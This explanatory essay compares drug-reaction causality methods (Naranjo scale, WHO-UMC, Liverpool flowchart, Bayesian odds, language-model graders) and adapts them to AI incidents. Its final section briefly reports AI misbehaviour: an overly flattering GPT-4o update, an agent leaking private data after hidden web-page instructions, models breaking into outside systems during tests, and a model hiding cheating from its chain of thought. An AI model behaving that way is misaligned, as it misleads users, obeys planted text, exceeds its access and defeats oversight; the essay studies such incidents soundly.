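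| 2 | Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Did it come back when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Could something else have caused it without the drug? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6 | Did it come back when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
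| 7 | Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Was it worse on a higher dose, or milder on a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug, or one like it, before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Did any objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The total can range from −4 to +13. A score of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 is "probable", 1 to 4 is "possible", and 0 or less is "doubtful".

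The woman gets one point because the medical literature already describes the cough, two because it began after her first tablet, and one because it cleared up when she stopped. She gets two more because her doctor ruled out other causes, and one because the doctor heard the cough. The other five questions add no points, because nobody gave her the drug again or a placebo, measured her blood level or changed her dose, and she had never taken a drug of this kind before. Her total is 7, which is "probable", the same grade as under WHO-UMC. If she restarted the tablets and the cough returned, she would gain two points and reach 9, which is "definite".

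Question 5 matters most in a case like hers. If she'd had a cold that could have caused the cough by itself, she would lose a point instead of gaining two, and her total would fall from 7 to 4, or "possible". If her doctor hadn't properly investigated other causes, the answer should be "don't know", for a total of 5. The instructions reserve "no" for cases in which someone has searched completely and systematically for other causes, and many reports can't meet that standard.

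The scoring is harder to defend where "no" and "don't know" both score zero, as they do on six of the ten questions, including the one about dechallenge. If the woman had stopped the tablets and gone on coughing for months, she would lose only the one point for improvement. Her total of 6 would still be "probable", although most doctors would by then be looking for another explanation. "Probable" would be hard to justify under WHO-UMC, which requires improvement after stopping the drug for that category.

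The instructions in LiverTox also make an odd exception for rechallenge. An assessor may answer "yes" to question 4 without any rechallenge if the causal link is well known and giving the drug again would be clinically or ethically impossible. Lisinopril can also cause a dangerous swelling of the face and throat, and no responsible doctor would risk causing it again. A patient with the swelling could score 9 and a patient with the cough 7, even if all their other answers were the same. The two extra points would reflect how dangerous and well known the reaction is, and neither is evidence about what happened to that patient.

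Without this exception, a case often cannot be rated "definite". A patient who has never taken such a drug before scores no points on question 9. If the case also earns no points for rechallenge, placebo and toxic blood levels, the maximum score falls from 13 to 8, however convincing the rest of the evidence is.

This is partly because Naranjo's group designed the scale for controlled trials and registration studies of new medicines. In a trial, a patient may receive a placebo, and staff may routinely measure drug levels. Neither is usual in a doctor's office. Assessors adopted the scale for spontaneous reports anyway, because it is quick and easy to apply.

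The scale is also general-purpose, which makes it imprecise about particular diseases. A "yes" to question 2 earns two points whether the event began an hour or a year after the first dose. For liver injury, many specialists prefer the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), which sets numerical limits for timing and test results. In the scoring Manjhi and colleagues describe, onset between 5 and 90 days after the first dose earns two points, and an earlier or later onset earns one. If the abnormal test result falls by at least half within eight days of stopping the drug, the case gains three points, and if it rises again, the case loses two. The assessor must also work through a list of other causes of liver disease, and the case can lose up to three points if one of them looks highly probable. According to LiverTox, the Naranjo scale is easier to use than RUCAM but less accurate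 for liver injury. RUCAM's limits are specific to liver injury, so they are of little use for judging other reactions, such as a cough.

### The Liverpool flowchart

A Liverpool group studying children whose hospital admissions might have been due to medicines found that many of Naranjo's questions did not fit their cases, so assessors kept answering "don't know". Each such answer scores zero, so a case can get a low total because nobody could answer the questions, even if all the available evidence points to the drug. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's replacement for the scale.

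Seven investigators graded the first 40 cases with the Naranjo scale, and only 8 of their 280 grades were "definite". Some children had repeated bouts of fever with a dangerously low white-cell count during chemotherapy. The investigators unanimously considered these definite drug reactions, but the scores fell short of the 9 points the scale requires for a "definite" grade.

Gallagher and colleagues also point out that neither the original paper nor any later one had justified the points or the cut-offs. For example, none had explained why a positive rechallenge should be worth exactly twice as much as recovery on stopping the drug, or why "probable" should begin at 5.

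They reviewed each of the ten questions, keeping the one about earlier reports and dropping the one about placebos. They merged the dose question into those about stopping and restarting the drug, and added a question to cover events that leave lasting damage. They thought Naranjo's wording on other causes made it hard to answer "no", so they asked instead how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event, with "unsure" as an option. They changed the question about objective evidence to ask for signs of the mechanism by which the drug did harm, because a test that only confirms the event doesn't help explain it.

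The most important change was to treat a previous reaction to the same drug as a positive rechallenge. A child who developed the same fever after an earlier course of chemotherapy has, in effect, already had a positive rechallenge. The Naranjo scale gives one point for a previous reaction and two for a positive rechallenge.

The group also replaced the points with a flowchart. Each answer leads the assessor to another question or to a final grade of "unlikely", "possible", "probable" or "definite". If nobody could have observed a recovery after stopping the drug, as with a vaccine given only once, the assessor follows the "yes" branch, so an unanswerable question no longer lowers the grade.

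With the new tool, 125 of the 280 grades for the same 40 cases were "definite", up from 8. This increase doesn't show that the new tool is more accurate, because there was no independent way to find out which reactions the drugs had really caused. The number was also high in large part because the sample included many children with cancer who had several courses of chemotherapy.

The flowchart probably did not solve the problem of unjustified weights. In an early version, 85% of the grades were "definite" because some branches led to that grade without a rechallenge or an earlier reaction. The investigators thought this was too many and rerouted those branches. The second version gave very different results, and they revised it again before agreeing that the third was satisfactory. The order of the questions and the destination of each branch now determine the grade, as points did before,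 and seven people set both by consensus. Gallagher and colleagues plausibly argue that yes-or-no decisions should transfer between drugs and settings better than weights do, and they acknowledge the risk of groupthink.

Mouton and colleagues tried the tool on adult patients in South Africa and found that it could leave evidence out. When an assessor is unsure whether a disease caused the event, the tool skips the rechallenge question, so a positive rechallenge may go unused in the doubtful cases where it would help most. In practice, assessors used information about rechallenge and earlier reactions in only about half of the assessments.

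Because "definite" now requires one or the other, all four assessors felt that following the flowchart led them towards "probable" in cases they considered definite. In one of these cases, a patient on insulin had dangerously low blood sugar. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so few doctors would want a rechallenge before blaming it. Both assessors who graded this case by WHO-UMC chose the top category, and both who used the flowchart chose "probable". The assessors also didn't know how to proceed when the patient had died, when two drugs might have acted together, or when the patient could have stopped the drug but hadn't.

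The case of the woman with the cough could reach no higher than "probable" on the flowchart without a rechallenge, because she had never taken this kind of drug before.

### The Bayesian method

None of these grades is a probability. One assessor might use "probable" to mean 60% and another might use it to mean 95%. The Bayesian method produces a number by using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Lane and four colleagues, including Naranjo, worked out the method for drug reactions. Their paper calls the scoring rules of published methods, including the 1981 scale, arbitrary.

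The calculation uses odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that the drug caused an event mean one chance for every four against, or a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. The assessor begins with the *prior odds*, which describe a typical patient who took the drug and had this kind of event, and then adjusts them for the details of the case:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

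A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the drug caused the event, divided by the probability of seeing it if something else did. A ratio above 1 favours the drug, a ratio below 1 favours another cause, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Lane and colleagues sort the evidence into five groups: the patient's history, the timing, the characteristics of the event, dechallenge and rechallenge.

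The prior odds come from comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't:

prior odds = (rate with the drug − rate without it) ÷ rate without it.

In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 people who start the tablets develop a cough within a month, compared with 40 of every 1,000 similar people who don't take them. The tablets account for about 10 of the 50 coughs and other causes for 40, so the prior odds are 1 to 4.

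Now add the woman's details. Say that a cough is three times as likely to start around the two-week mark if the tablets caused it as if something else did. A dry cough without fever or a runny nose might be twice as likely with the tablets as the cause. If 90% of coughs from the tablets would clear up within three weeks of stopping, and 45% of other coughs would clear up in the same time, the ratio for dechallenge is also 2. Then

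1/4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3.

The odds are now 3 to 1 that the tablets caused the cough, a probability of 75%. If she restarted the tablets and the cough returned, the odds would rise to 30 to 1, or about 97%, assuming that result is ten times as likely if the tablets caused the original cough as if something else did.

The result depends heavily on the prior odds. If the tablets caused only one in 100 of the coughs among people taking them, the prior odds would be 1 to 99, and the same evidence would give a probability of only 11%. On the Naranjo scale, this kind of background knowledge can add at most one point, the one for earlier reports.

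### A real case, worked through

Lane and colleagues illustrate the method with a 17-month-old boy in Montreal. He had a cold that led to an infection in both ears, and his paediatrician prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin. Diarrhoea began within a day, lasted throughout the ten-day course, and stopped within two days of the last dose. The cause could have been the antibiotic, the virus, or an unrelated stomach infection.

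In a local study of more than 1,300 children taking amoxicillin, about 10% had diarrhoea within a week. The share who would have had it anyway was estimated from an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit was about 2.5%, the rate among children on the antibiotic with the lowest rate in the study, because that antibiotic may have caused some of their diarrhoea. The lower limit was about 1.9%, the weekly rate for small children in general, who have roughly one bout a year, because a child with a virus is at higher risk. The estimate chosen was 2%, which makes the prior odds (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4.

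| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | – | 4.0 | 80% |
| He went to day care, and it was December | 0.36 | 1.44 | 59% |
| Diarrhoea began within a day | 1.2 | 1.73 | 63% |
| It lasted for the whole course | 3.2 | 5.53 | 85% |
| It stopped within two days of the last dose | 1.6 | 8.85 | 90% |
| No rechallenge | 1.0 | 8.85 | 90% |

Diarrhoea within a day of the first dose hardly changes the odds that the drug was the cause, because the virus could easily have produced it at that point too. The recovery after the last dose is also weak evidence. After so many days, diarrhoea from an infection would have had a 41% chance of ending in that two-day window, compared with 66% for diarrhoea from the drug.

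In the boy's own record, the strongest evidence that the drug caused his diarrhoea was how long it lasted. The authors put the chance of such a long bout at 70% if the drug was the cause and 22% if it wasn't. They admit they completely missed the importance of this when they first assessed the case informally.

The same boy's case looks different on the Naranjo scale. He would get one point for earlier reports, two for timing and one for recovery on stopping the drug, and lose one because an infection could have caused the diarrhoea. His total would be 3, or "possible". The WHO-UMC system would probably also rate the case "possible", since his illness offered another explanation. Naranjo scoring deducts a point simply because another cause is possible, whereas the Bayesian calculation takes account of how well that cause explains what happened. The Naranjo scale also has no item for how long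 the diarrhoea lasted.

### Where the numbers come from

Only the prior odds in this example rest mainly on data. One of the authors, a paediatrician, estimated most of the other probabilities from clinical experience. Lane and colleagues defend this by treating probability as a degree of belief. An assessor's probability for a claim is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. On this view, assessors who refuse to give numbers still have opinions about likelihood, and leaving those opinions unstated makes contradictions harder to spot.

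This is a good reason to write the numbers down, though doing so doesn't make them accurate. The authors recommend repeating the calculation with different values to see whether the conclusion changes. If the ratio for the boy's long illness were 1.6 instead of 3.2, the probability would drop from 90% to 82%, which would hardly affect anyone's decision. If the background rate of diarrhoea were 5% instead of 2%, the prior odds would fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the final probability to about 69%.

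Multiplying separate ratios also assumes independence, meaning that once the cause is fixed, one piece of evidence does not make another more or less likely. "No fever" and "no runny nose" violate this assumption because people with colds tend to have both symptoms or neither. If an assessor gave each a ratio of 2 and multiplied them, the woman's odds would rise fourfold on what is largely a single fact. The full version of the method avoids this double counting by estimating each probability given the evidence already used. For the boy, the chance of recovery after the last dose was calculated only among bouts of diarrhoea that had already lasted that long.

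When a patient takes several drugs, the assessor compares each drug with the non-drug causes as if it were the only suspect, then combines the results. Suppose two drugs each have odds of 3 to 1 against the non-drug causes, and only one of the three explanations can be true. The explanations are then weighted 3, 3 and 1, so each drug has a probability of 3/7, or 43%, and the non-drug causes have 1/7, or 14%. The usual practice with the Naranjo scale is to score each drug separately and blame the one with the highest total, which doesn't show how close the probabilities were. If the drugs might have acted together, the Bayesian assessor must list that as another possible cause.

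Lane and colleagues concede that their method takes more work than the others and, in the form they describe, isn't suitable for filing large numbers of reports quickly. That is a serious limitation for an agency that handles as many reports as EMA. An assessor needs the rate of the event with and without the drug, the usual time to onset for each possible cause, and the usual course of recovery. For a new drug or a rare event, much of this information may not exist. The method also isn't standardised, so two careful people could break the same case into different questions and get different answers. Lane and colleagues thought the effort worthwhile when the answer to a particular case matters, and hoped that ready-made models for particular diseases would reduce it.

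*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network that the pharmacovigilance centre in Porto has used since 2018 to help when experts are busy or unavailable. The network models how different facts in a report affect each other's probabilities. It cut the time needed to grade a case from days to hours. For example, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and recovered within a day of stopping it and taking a steroid. The network assigned an 83% probability to the grade "probable".

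The 83% is the chance that the centre's expert would have graded the case "probable", not the chance that ciprofloxacin caused the hives. The network imitates global introspection, using more than 12 years of reports and expert grades, and Algarvio and colleagues acknowledge that it may repeat the expert's biases. If the expert was too quick to blame antibiotics, the network's results will probably be skewed in the same way.

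## How far assessors agree, and whether their grades are right

Another expert might have graded the Porto centre's cases differently, and even a grade that every expert agrees on might be wrong. If two doctors had been taught that lisinopril never causes a cough, they would agree that the woman's case was "unlikely", and both would be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because when two doctors grade the same case differently, at least one of them is wrong.

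Most research measures agreement, which requires only a set of cases and a few assessors. To test accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know whether the drug was responsible, and such cases are rare. According to *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo*, nobody had validated either the WHO-UMC system or the Naranjo scale when that paper appeared.

### Measuring agreement

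Two assessors will sometimes give the same grade by luck, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two assessors agree on 80 of 100 cases. If each calls half the cases "probable" and half "possible", they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each instead calls 90% of the cases "possible", they would agree on about 82 by chance, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero.

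Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the assessors, so small differences between studies mean little. By convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "good" or "substantial".

### Do explicit rules help?

Assessors agreed more closely when they used the Naranjo scale in its first test. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) had two physicians and four pharmacists grade 63 suspected reactions using only the usual definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Kappa between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Six weeks later the same people graded the same cases with the ten-question scale, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. One would expect this, since people who answer the same questions and add up the same points have fewer ways to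 differ. But the assessors had already seen the cases, which came from published reports, and those tend to be more complete than the reports agencies receive.

The Liverpool group got a much lower figure for the same scale. When its seven investigators graded their first 40 cases, kappa was 0.45 with the Naranjo scale and 0.48 with their new flowchart. Those cases had also helped to shape the flowchart, so Gallagher and colleagues ran a fairer test on 40 new ones, where kappa was 0.44 with Naranjo and 0.60 with the flowchart. The gap in "definite" grades was as wide as before (4 of 280 with Naranjo, 133 of 280 with the flowchart).

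Two assessors gave the same grade about as often with Naranjo (74% of the time) as with the flowchart (75%), based on a calculation from the published kappas and the totals for each grade. Kappa was higher for the flowchart because the assessors used three of its grades freely, whereas 98% of their Naranjo grades were "possible" or "probable", which makes agreement by chance more likely. Spreading cases across more grades still helps, because a scale that puts nearly everything in the middle is of little use to a safety agency. But disagreements can be larger with the flowchart. On the first 40 cases, every pair of investigators differed by two or more grades at least once when using it, while 17 of the 21 pairs never did so with Naranjo.

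Mouton and colleagues, in Cape Town, then tested the flowchart with assessors who had not designed it, to choose a method for a survey of hospital admissions. A physician, a clinical pharmacologist and two clinical pharmacists graded 48 cases. For each case, two assessors picked at random used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the flowchart. The pairs gave the same grade in 34 cases with WHO-UMC and in 22 with the flowchart. Kappa was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for the flowchart.

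Most people would have predicted the opposite result, since WHO-UMC leaves nearly everything to judgement. Practice may explain part of it, because all four assessors were used to global introspection and none had tried the flowchart before a self-guided training session. They also complained of being steered towards "probable" and of gaps in the guidance, both of which may have contributed. Flowcharts may also reduce agreement because a single different answer can send two assessors down separate branches, even if they agree on the rest of the case.

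*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten methods on 44 cases from one Brazilian hospital. Agreement among the four assessors was poor for every method, with kappas from 0.15 to 0.36. WHO-UMC tied for the highest, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the methods reliably. Three of the assessors were final-year pharmacy students with 12 hours of training, and the 44 cases came from only 24 reports.

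| Study | Assessors | Cases | Kappa, judgement with defined grades | Kappa, Naranjo scale | Kappa, Liverpool flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 | 63 | 0.21–0.40 | 0.69–0.86 | – |
| Gallagher and colleagues, new cases | 7 | 40 | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 | 48 | 0.61 | – | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 | 44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

With both scoring tools, assessors agreed most in the study that introduced the tool and much less elsewhere. Mouton and colleagues also cite two studies in which assessors agreed about as well using their judgement as using the Naranjo scale. Agreement on a new form for grading AI incidents could easily show the same drop, so its designers' agreement figures would be weak evidence that other people could use it.

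### Where assessors differ

In Cape Town, most of the disagreement came from two of the flowchart's questions. The first asks how likely it is that an underlying disease caused the event. The physician and the pharmacologist answered "low" 17 times out of 27, and the two pharmacists did so 7 times out of 28. Pharmacists and physicians had also disagreed about other possible causes in the 1981 study. The second question asks for objective evidence of the mechanism by which the drug did harm. The assessors answered "yes" nine times, and one pharmacist gave seven of those answers. A flowchart doesn't remove the need for judgement if answering its questions takes as much judgement as grading the whole case.

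Senior experts have the same difficulty. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 study in which five of them independently assessed 31 drug-event pairs. Their overall agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.05), and agreement on the search for causes other than the drug was still low (kappa 0.12).

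However, individual assessors are fairly consistent in their own judgements. One of the Cape Town assessors leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team that reviewed the same 25 patients' records a year apart largely reached the same conclusions about whether a drug had caused harm (kappa 0.74), while kappa between different assessors was 0.24. Assessors seem to have stable personal standards that differ from their colleagues'.

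FDA staff make a similar point in *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), writing that the way clinicians decide whether a drug caused an event is "not well defined beyond general principles". In one FDA project, three experts graded reports on a five-point scale. Even after the researchers merged the grades into two groups ("certain", "probable" and "possible" in one, "unlikely" and "unassessable" in the other), all three experts agreed on only 61% of reports, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen a group by tossing a coin.

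### Testing whether the grades are true

When the right answer isn't known, studies usually compare grades with a panel's opinion instead. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in Japan in which one physician scored 1,579 suspected reactions in hospital patients. Two physicians then discussed the reactions and accepted 997 (63%) as real, including 94% of those that had scored 5 or more, the threshold for "probable". This is reassuring about high scores, as far as the two physicians' opinions can be trusted.

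Algorithms have done worse in other comparisons with panels. At the pharmacovigilance centre in Bordeaux, staff using the French national algorithm graded 74% of a set of drug-event pairs "doubtful". A panel of senior experts, who discussed the same pairs until they agreed, put the median probability that the drug was responsible at 58%. *Comparison of three methods* (Théophile, André and colleagues, 2013) also used a panel's consensus as the reference, this time for the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool flowchart. By Mouton and colleagues' account, the two had identical sensitivity (the share of real reactions that a method recognises) and specificity (the share of other events that it correctly rules out). So the redesign may have changed the labels on cases without making them more accurate.

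All these studies measure agreement with a panel, whose members can settle on a single answer through discussion and still be wrong. Laboratory findings would be a better reference, where they exist. Abuzgaia and Rieder compared both tools with objective findings at a Canadian clinic that investigates suspected reactions, but only 529 of its 924 patient charts contained such findings. Those 529 are probably not typical, because doctors order tests for some kinds of reaction more than others.

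The Naranjo scale is less sensitive for liver injury than the specialist method RUCAM, according to the review *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis*, which cites a sensitivity of 54% and a negative predictive value of 29% for the scale. If those figures are right, the scale misses nearly half of the liver injuries that drugs cause, and about 71% of its negative results are wrong.

Placebo groups provide the nearest thing to a known answer, because a dummy pill contains no drug that could have caused the event. In two cancer trials, clinicians judged whether each adverse event was related to the study drug without knowing which patients were taking it. They attributed 47% of the events in one placebo group to the drug, and 50% in the other. When the same patient had the same event at several visits, the clinicians changed their attribution at least once in about a third of cases.

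Not all of these judgements are errors. A clinician who knows that a patient may well be taking the drug can reasonably call nausea "possibly related", and *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, an analysis of several placebo-controlled trials, found that a very high proportion of the events that clinicians blamed on the treatment were rated "possibly" related. It recommends dropping these judgements from blinded placebo-controlled trials, because comparing the two groups is a better way to measure the drug's effects. Agencies that receive spontaneous reports have no placebo group, but they should at least expect that many of their "possible" cases would have happened without the drug.

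### Language models as graders

FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, far more than experts can grade by hand, so several groups have tried using large language models. Nearly all measure success by agreement with human graders, so the problems above also affect their results.

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system of four AI agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks whether the drug's label lists the event, one decides whether the event is a sign others can observe or a symptom only the patient can feel, and one writes an analysis of the case. The system's final Naranjo grade matched the human reference for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FAERS reports, with a kappa of 0.59.

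The test was easier than that percentage suggests. Both the humans and the system scored five of the ten Naranjo questions zero for every pair, because the reports lacked the necessary information. One unusual report supplied 371 of the pairs. A junior assessor, not MARCA itself, assigned the system's points after reading the agents' output. A junior assessor, apparently the same person, had also drafted the human reference scores, which a senior expert then reviewed.

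Agreement was weakest on whether something other than the drug could have caused the event, the question that also divides human experts. Raw agreement was 85.4%, but kappa was only 0.27. The MARCA-assisted score was lower than the reference for 205 pairs and higher for 23, so the system identified another possible cause more often. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish which score was right.

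Heckmann and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5.2, on 723 FAERS reports that three master's students and a drug-company doctor had graded, settling disagreements by discussion. The model's total Naranjo scores had almost no correlation with theirs (0.08). One cause was the question about timing, which the humans scored zero in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates. The model often awarded two points after inferring from context that the patient had taken the drug before the reaction. The model was stricter about objective evidence, giving no points in 247 cases where the humans had given one.

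The researchers then adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies. In a sample of 100 reports, agreement on the final grade rose from 45% to 72%. No single temperature was better than the others, so they attribute the gain to finding a suitable one for each case. But they searched for those temperatures by comparing the model's answers with the human ones. An agency with a new report has no human answer for comparison, so the 72% does not predict how well the method would do in ordinary use.

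Results were better on reports with fuller information. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on WHO-UMC grading, using 55 FAERS reports with complete treatment dates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the majority view of three experts in 80% of assessments, with a kappa of 0.64. It identified 90% of the "unlikely" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones. Across five runs on the same cases, its grades agreed with each other more closely than the experts' grades did (kappa 0.92 against 0.76). The model was therefore repeating many of its mistakes, so running it again cannot replace a second grader.

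Picking the main suspect from a list of drugs is easier. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this task in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, using 50 reports that apparently made up most of Ha and colleagues' sample. The models named a drug that the experts had also chosen in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 87% for pharmacy students and 78% for the designations in the original reports. The experts had named two or more drugs in 28 of the 45 cases that counted, so there was often more than one right answer.

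The successors to these models may well do better, but a more capable model would still receive reports without dates, and researchers would still have to score it against experts who disagree.

FDA reviewers had practical objections to automated grading too, although Ball and colleagues' account mostly concerns older machine-learning tools. They welcomed software that found duplicate reports, because a person can check a suggested match quickly. To check a causal grade, they would have to assess the case themselves, so the software would save no time. They also feared it would misclassify an important report, and they asked to see the components behind a grade as well as the result.

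### Making grades more dependable

Assessors can learn to agree by practising on the same cases. Ha and colleagues' three experts missed their agreement target on the first five practice reports. After they discussed their differences, kappa was 0.64 on the next five reports and 0.76 in the main study. The study had no comparison group, and discussion can also lead assessors to share a mistake, but the exercise takes little effort. Practice would matter even more for AI incidents, where a psychiatrist and a software engineer might differ over the same chatbot transcript at least as much as the physicians and pharmacists differed over their cases.

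Each case needs two graders who work separately, with a third person to settle disagreements. A single grade may reflect the assessor's habits more than the facts, and nobody can detect this from the grade alone. If an AI developer grades an incident involving its own system, at least one grader should come from outside the company.

When two graders disagree, they should publish both grades and the reasons for each. Mouton and colleagues mention the criticism that maximising agreement suppresses disagreement, which is useful information. Suppose one assessor grades the woman's cough "probable" and another grades it "possible" because she had a cold. An average would hide the reason for the difference. If both grades are published with reasons, a reader learns that the case depends on whether the cold could explain the cough, and the agency knows to ask her doctor about it.

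Finally, assessors need to be able to call a case unassessable. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that the answer to four of the ten Naranjo questions was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. The scale has no grade for missing information, so an empty file comes out as "doubtful", which looks like evidence that the drug was harmless. WHO-UMC does have an "unassessable" grade, and in Cape Town, when one assessor used it, the other did too 77% of the time, a higher rate than for "probable" or "possible". Many news stories about AI incidents include no transcript or model version and would belong in this category until someone obtains the logs.

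## Judging whether an AI system caused one incident

Even with the logs of an AI incident, an assessor has to judge two causal links, a problem that seldom comes up with tablets. Lisinopril acts directly on the body, but an AI system first produces some behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply, and any harm depends on what people and other software do next. The *behaviour link* runs from the system's properties to its behaviour, and the *harm link* runs from that behaviour to the harm.

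Suppose a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the user is later found to have liver damage. The behaviour link would be weak if the user had spent an hour coaxing the chatbot into playing a reckless doctor, and it would fail if someone had faked the screenshot. The harm link would fail if the user never took the extra tablets, or if a blood test from the week before the chat already showed the damage. A single grade would hide the difference between the links when one is strong and the other fails.

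Lane and colleagues' test for drugs was whether the event would have happened as and when it did without the drug. The same test works for both links, but the assessor has to decide what "without" means. For the behaviour link, imagining no system at all is useless, because nothing the system did would have happened without it. The assessor needs to compare the system with a substitute, such as the previous version, a rival model, or the same model with one instruction removed. The choice of substitute can change the verdict. If every chatbot on the market would have given the same reply, nothing peculiar to this one caused it, although they may all share a defect. For the harm link, the natural comparison is the same person receiving a harmless reply, though that person might still have found the same bad advice elsewhere.

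### What exactly is the suspect?

A box of tablets identifies the substance, the strength and the batch, whereas an AI product's name doesn't identify the model version. The suspect in an AI incident is the model version together with its operator's instructions, the tools it could use and anything it had stored from earlier sessions. A change to any of these can alter the system's behaviour, and users may never hear about the change.

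*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two such changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the model became overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone had modified its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. Both products kept their names after the changes. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o daily that April used at least two versions, each a separate suspect, and an assessor who knows only the month can't tell which version produced a particular reply.

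Ezell and colleagues also sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves, into three groups. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the organisation's habits to the pilot's mistake. *System factors* include training data, training methods, the system prompt and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, made a choice or acted.

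If an agent emails a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions, poor filtering is a system factor and the web page is a contextual one. Different people can fix these two factors. The categories overlap, as Ezell and colleagues admit, because a badly specified goal can count as a system factor or a task factor.

For a causality assessor, the system factors roughly describe the suspected cause, and the contextual factors are the other possible causes. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this material and share it on request, because much of it is too sensitive for a public database. Their framework helps generate hypotheses about what went wrong but doesn't grade how likely each one is, and drug safety methods are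 more useful for that.

### Adapting the ten Naranjo questions

The table below adapts the Naranjo questions to AI for illustration.

| | Question for a drug | Question for an AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have earlier, conclusive reports described the reaction? | Have tests or earlier incidents shown this version behaving this way? | Carries over |
| 2 | Did the event begin after the drug? | Did the behaviour come before the harm? | Carries over |
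| 3 | Did it improve on stopping? | Did the harm ease when the person stopped using the system? Did the behaviour end when the developer restored an older version? | Changes |
| 4 | Did it return on restarting? | Does the behaviour recur in replay? Did the harm return when the person resumed use? | Changes |
| 5 | Could something else have caused it? | Could the user's request, planted text or a faulty tool explain the behaviour? Could illness, events or other people explain the harm? | Changes |
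| 6 | Did it return on a placebo? | None | Lapses |
| 7 | Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | Do the logs show the harmful output? | Changes |
| 8 | Was it worse on a higher dose? | Was it worse with more hours of use? | Changes |
| 9 | Had the patient reacted this way before? | Has this person had similar trouble with this system or one like it? | Carries over |
| 10 | Did objective evidence confirm the event? | Do medical, police or technical records confirm the harm? | Carries over |

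Earlier reports (question 1) are less useful than they look, because a report about the March version of a system may be weak evidence about the May version. But AI developers, unlike drug companies, can search their own records for the same behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which the models had broken into outside systems, but missed a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as severe.

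Dechallenge (question 3) can take two forms. The first is that a person stops using a chatbot and recovers, which is evidence about the harm link. This evidence is often weak, because the person may have stopped because relatives stepped in or a hospital admitted them, and either could explain the recovery. The second is that a developer restores an older version, which is evidence about the behaviour link. Since this changes the system for every user at once, the developer can compare how often the behaviour occurred before and after.

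Logs take the place of the blood test in question 7, and they are more exact for what they cover. Many contain the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as well as its output. An assessor shouldn't assume this reasoning is complete or accurate, because Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating.

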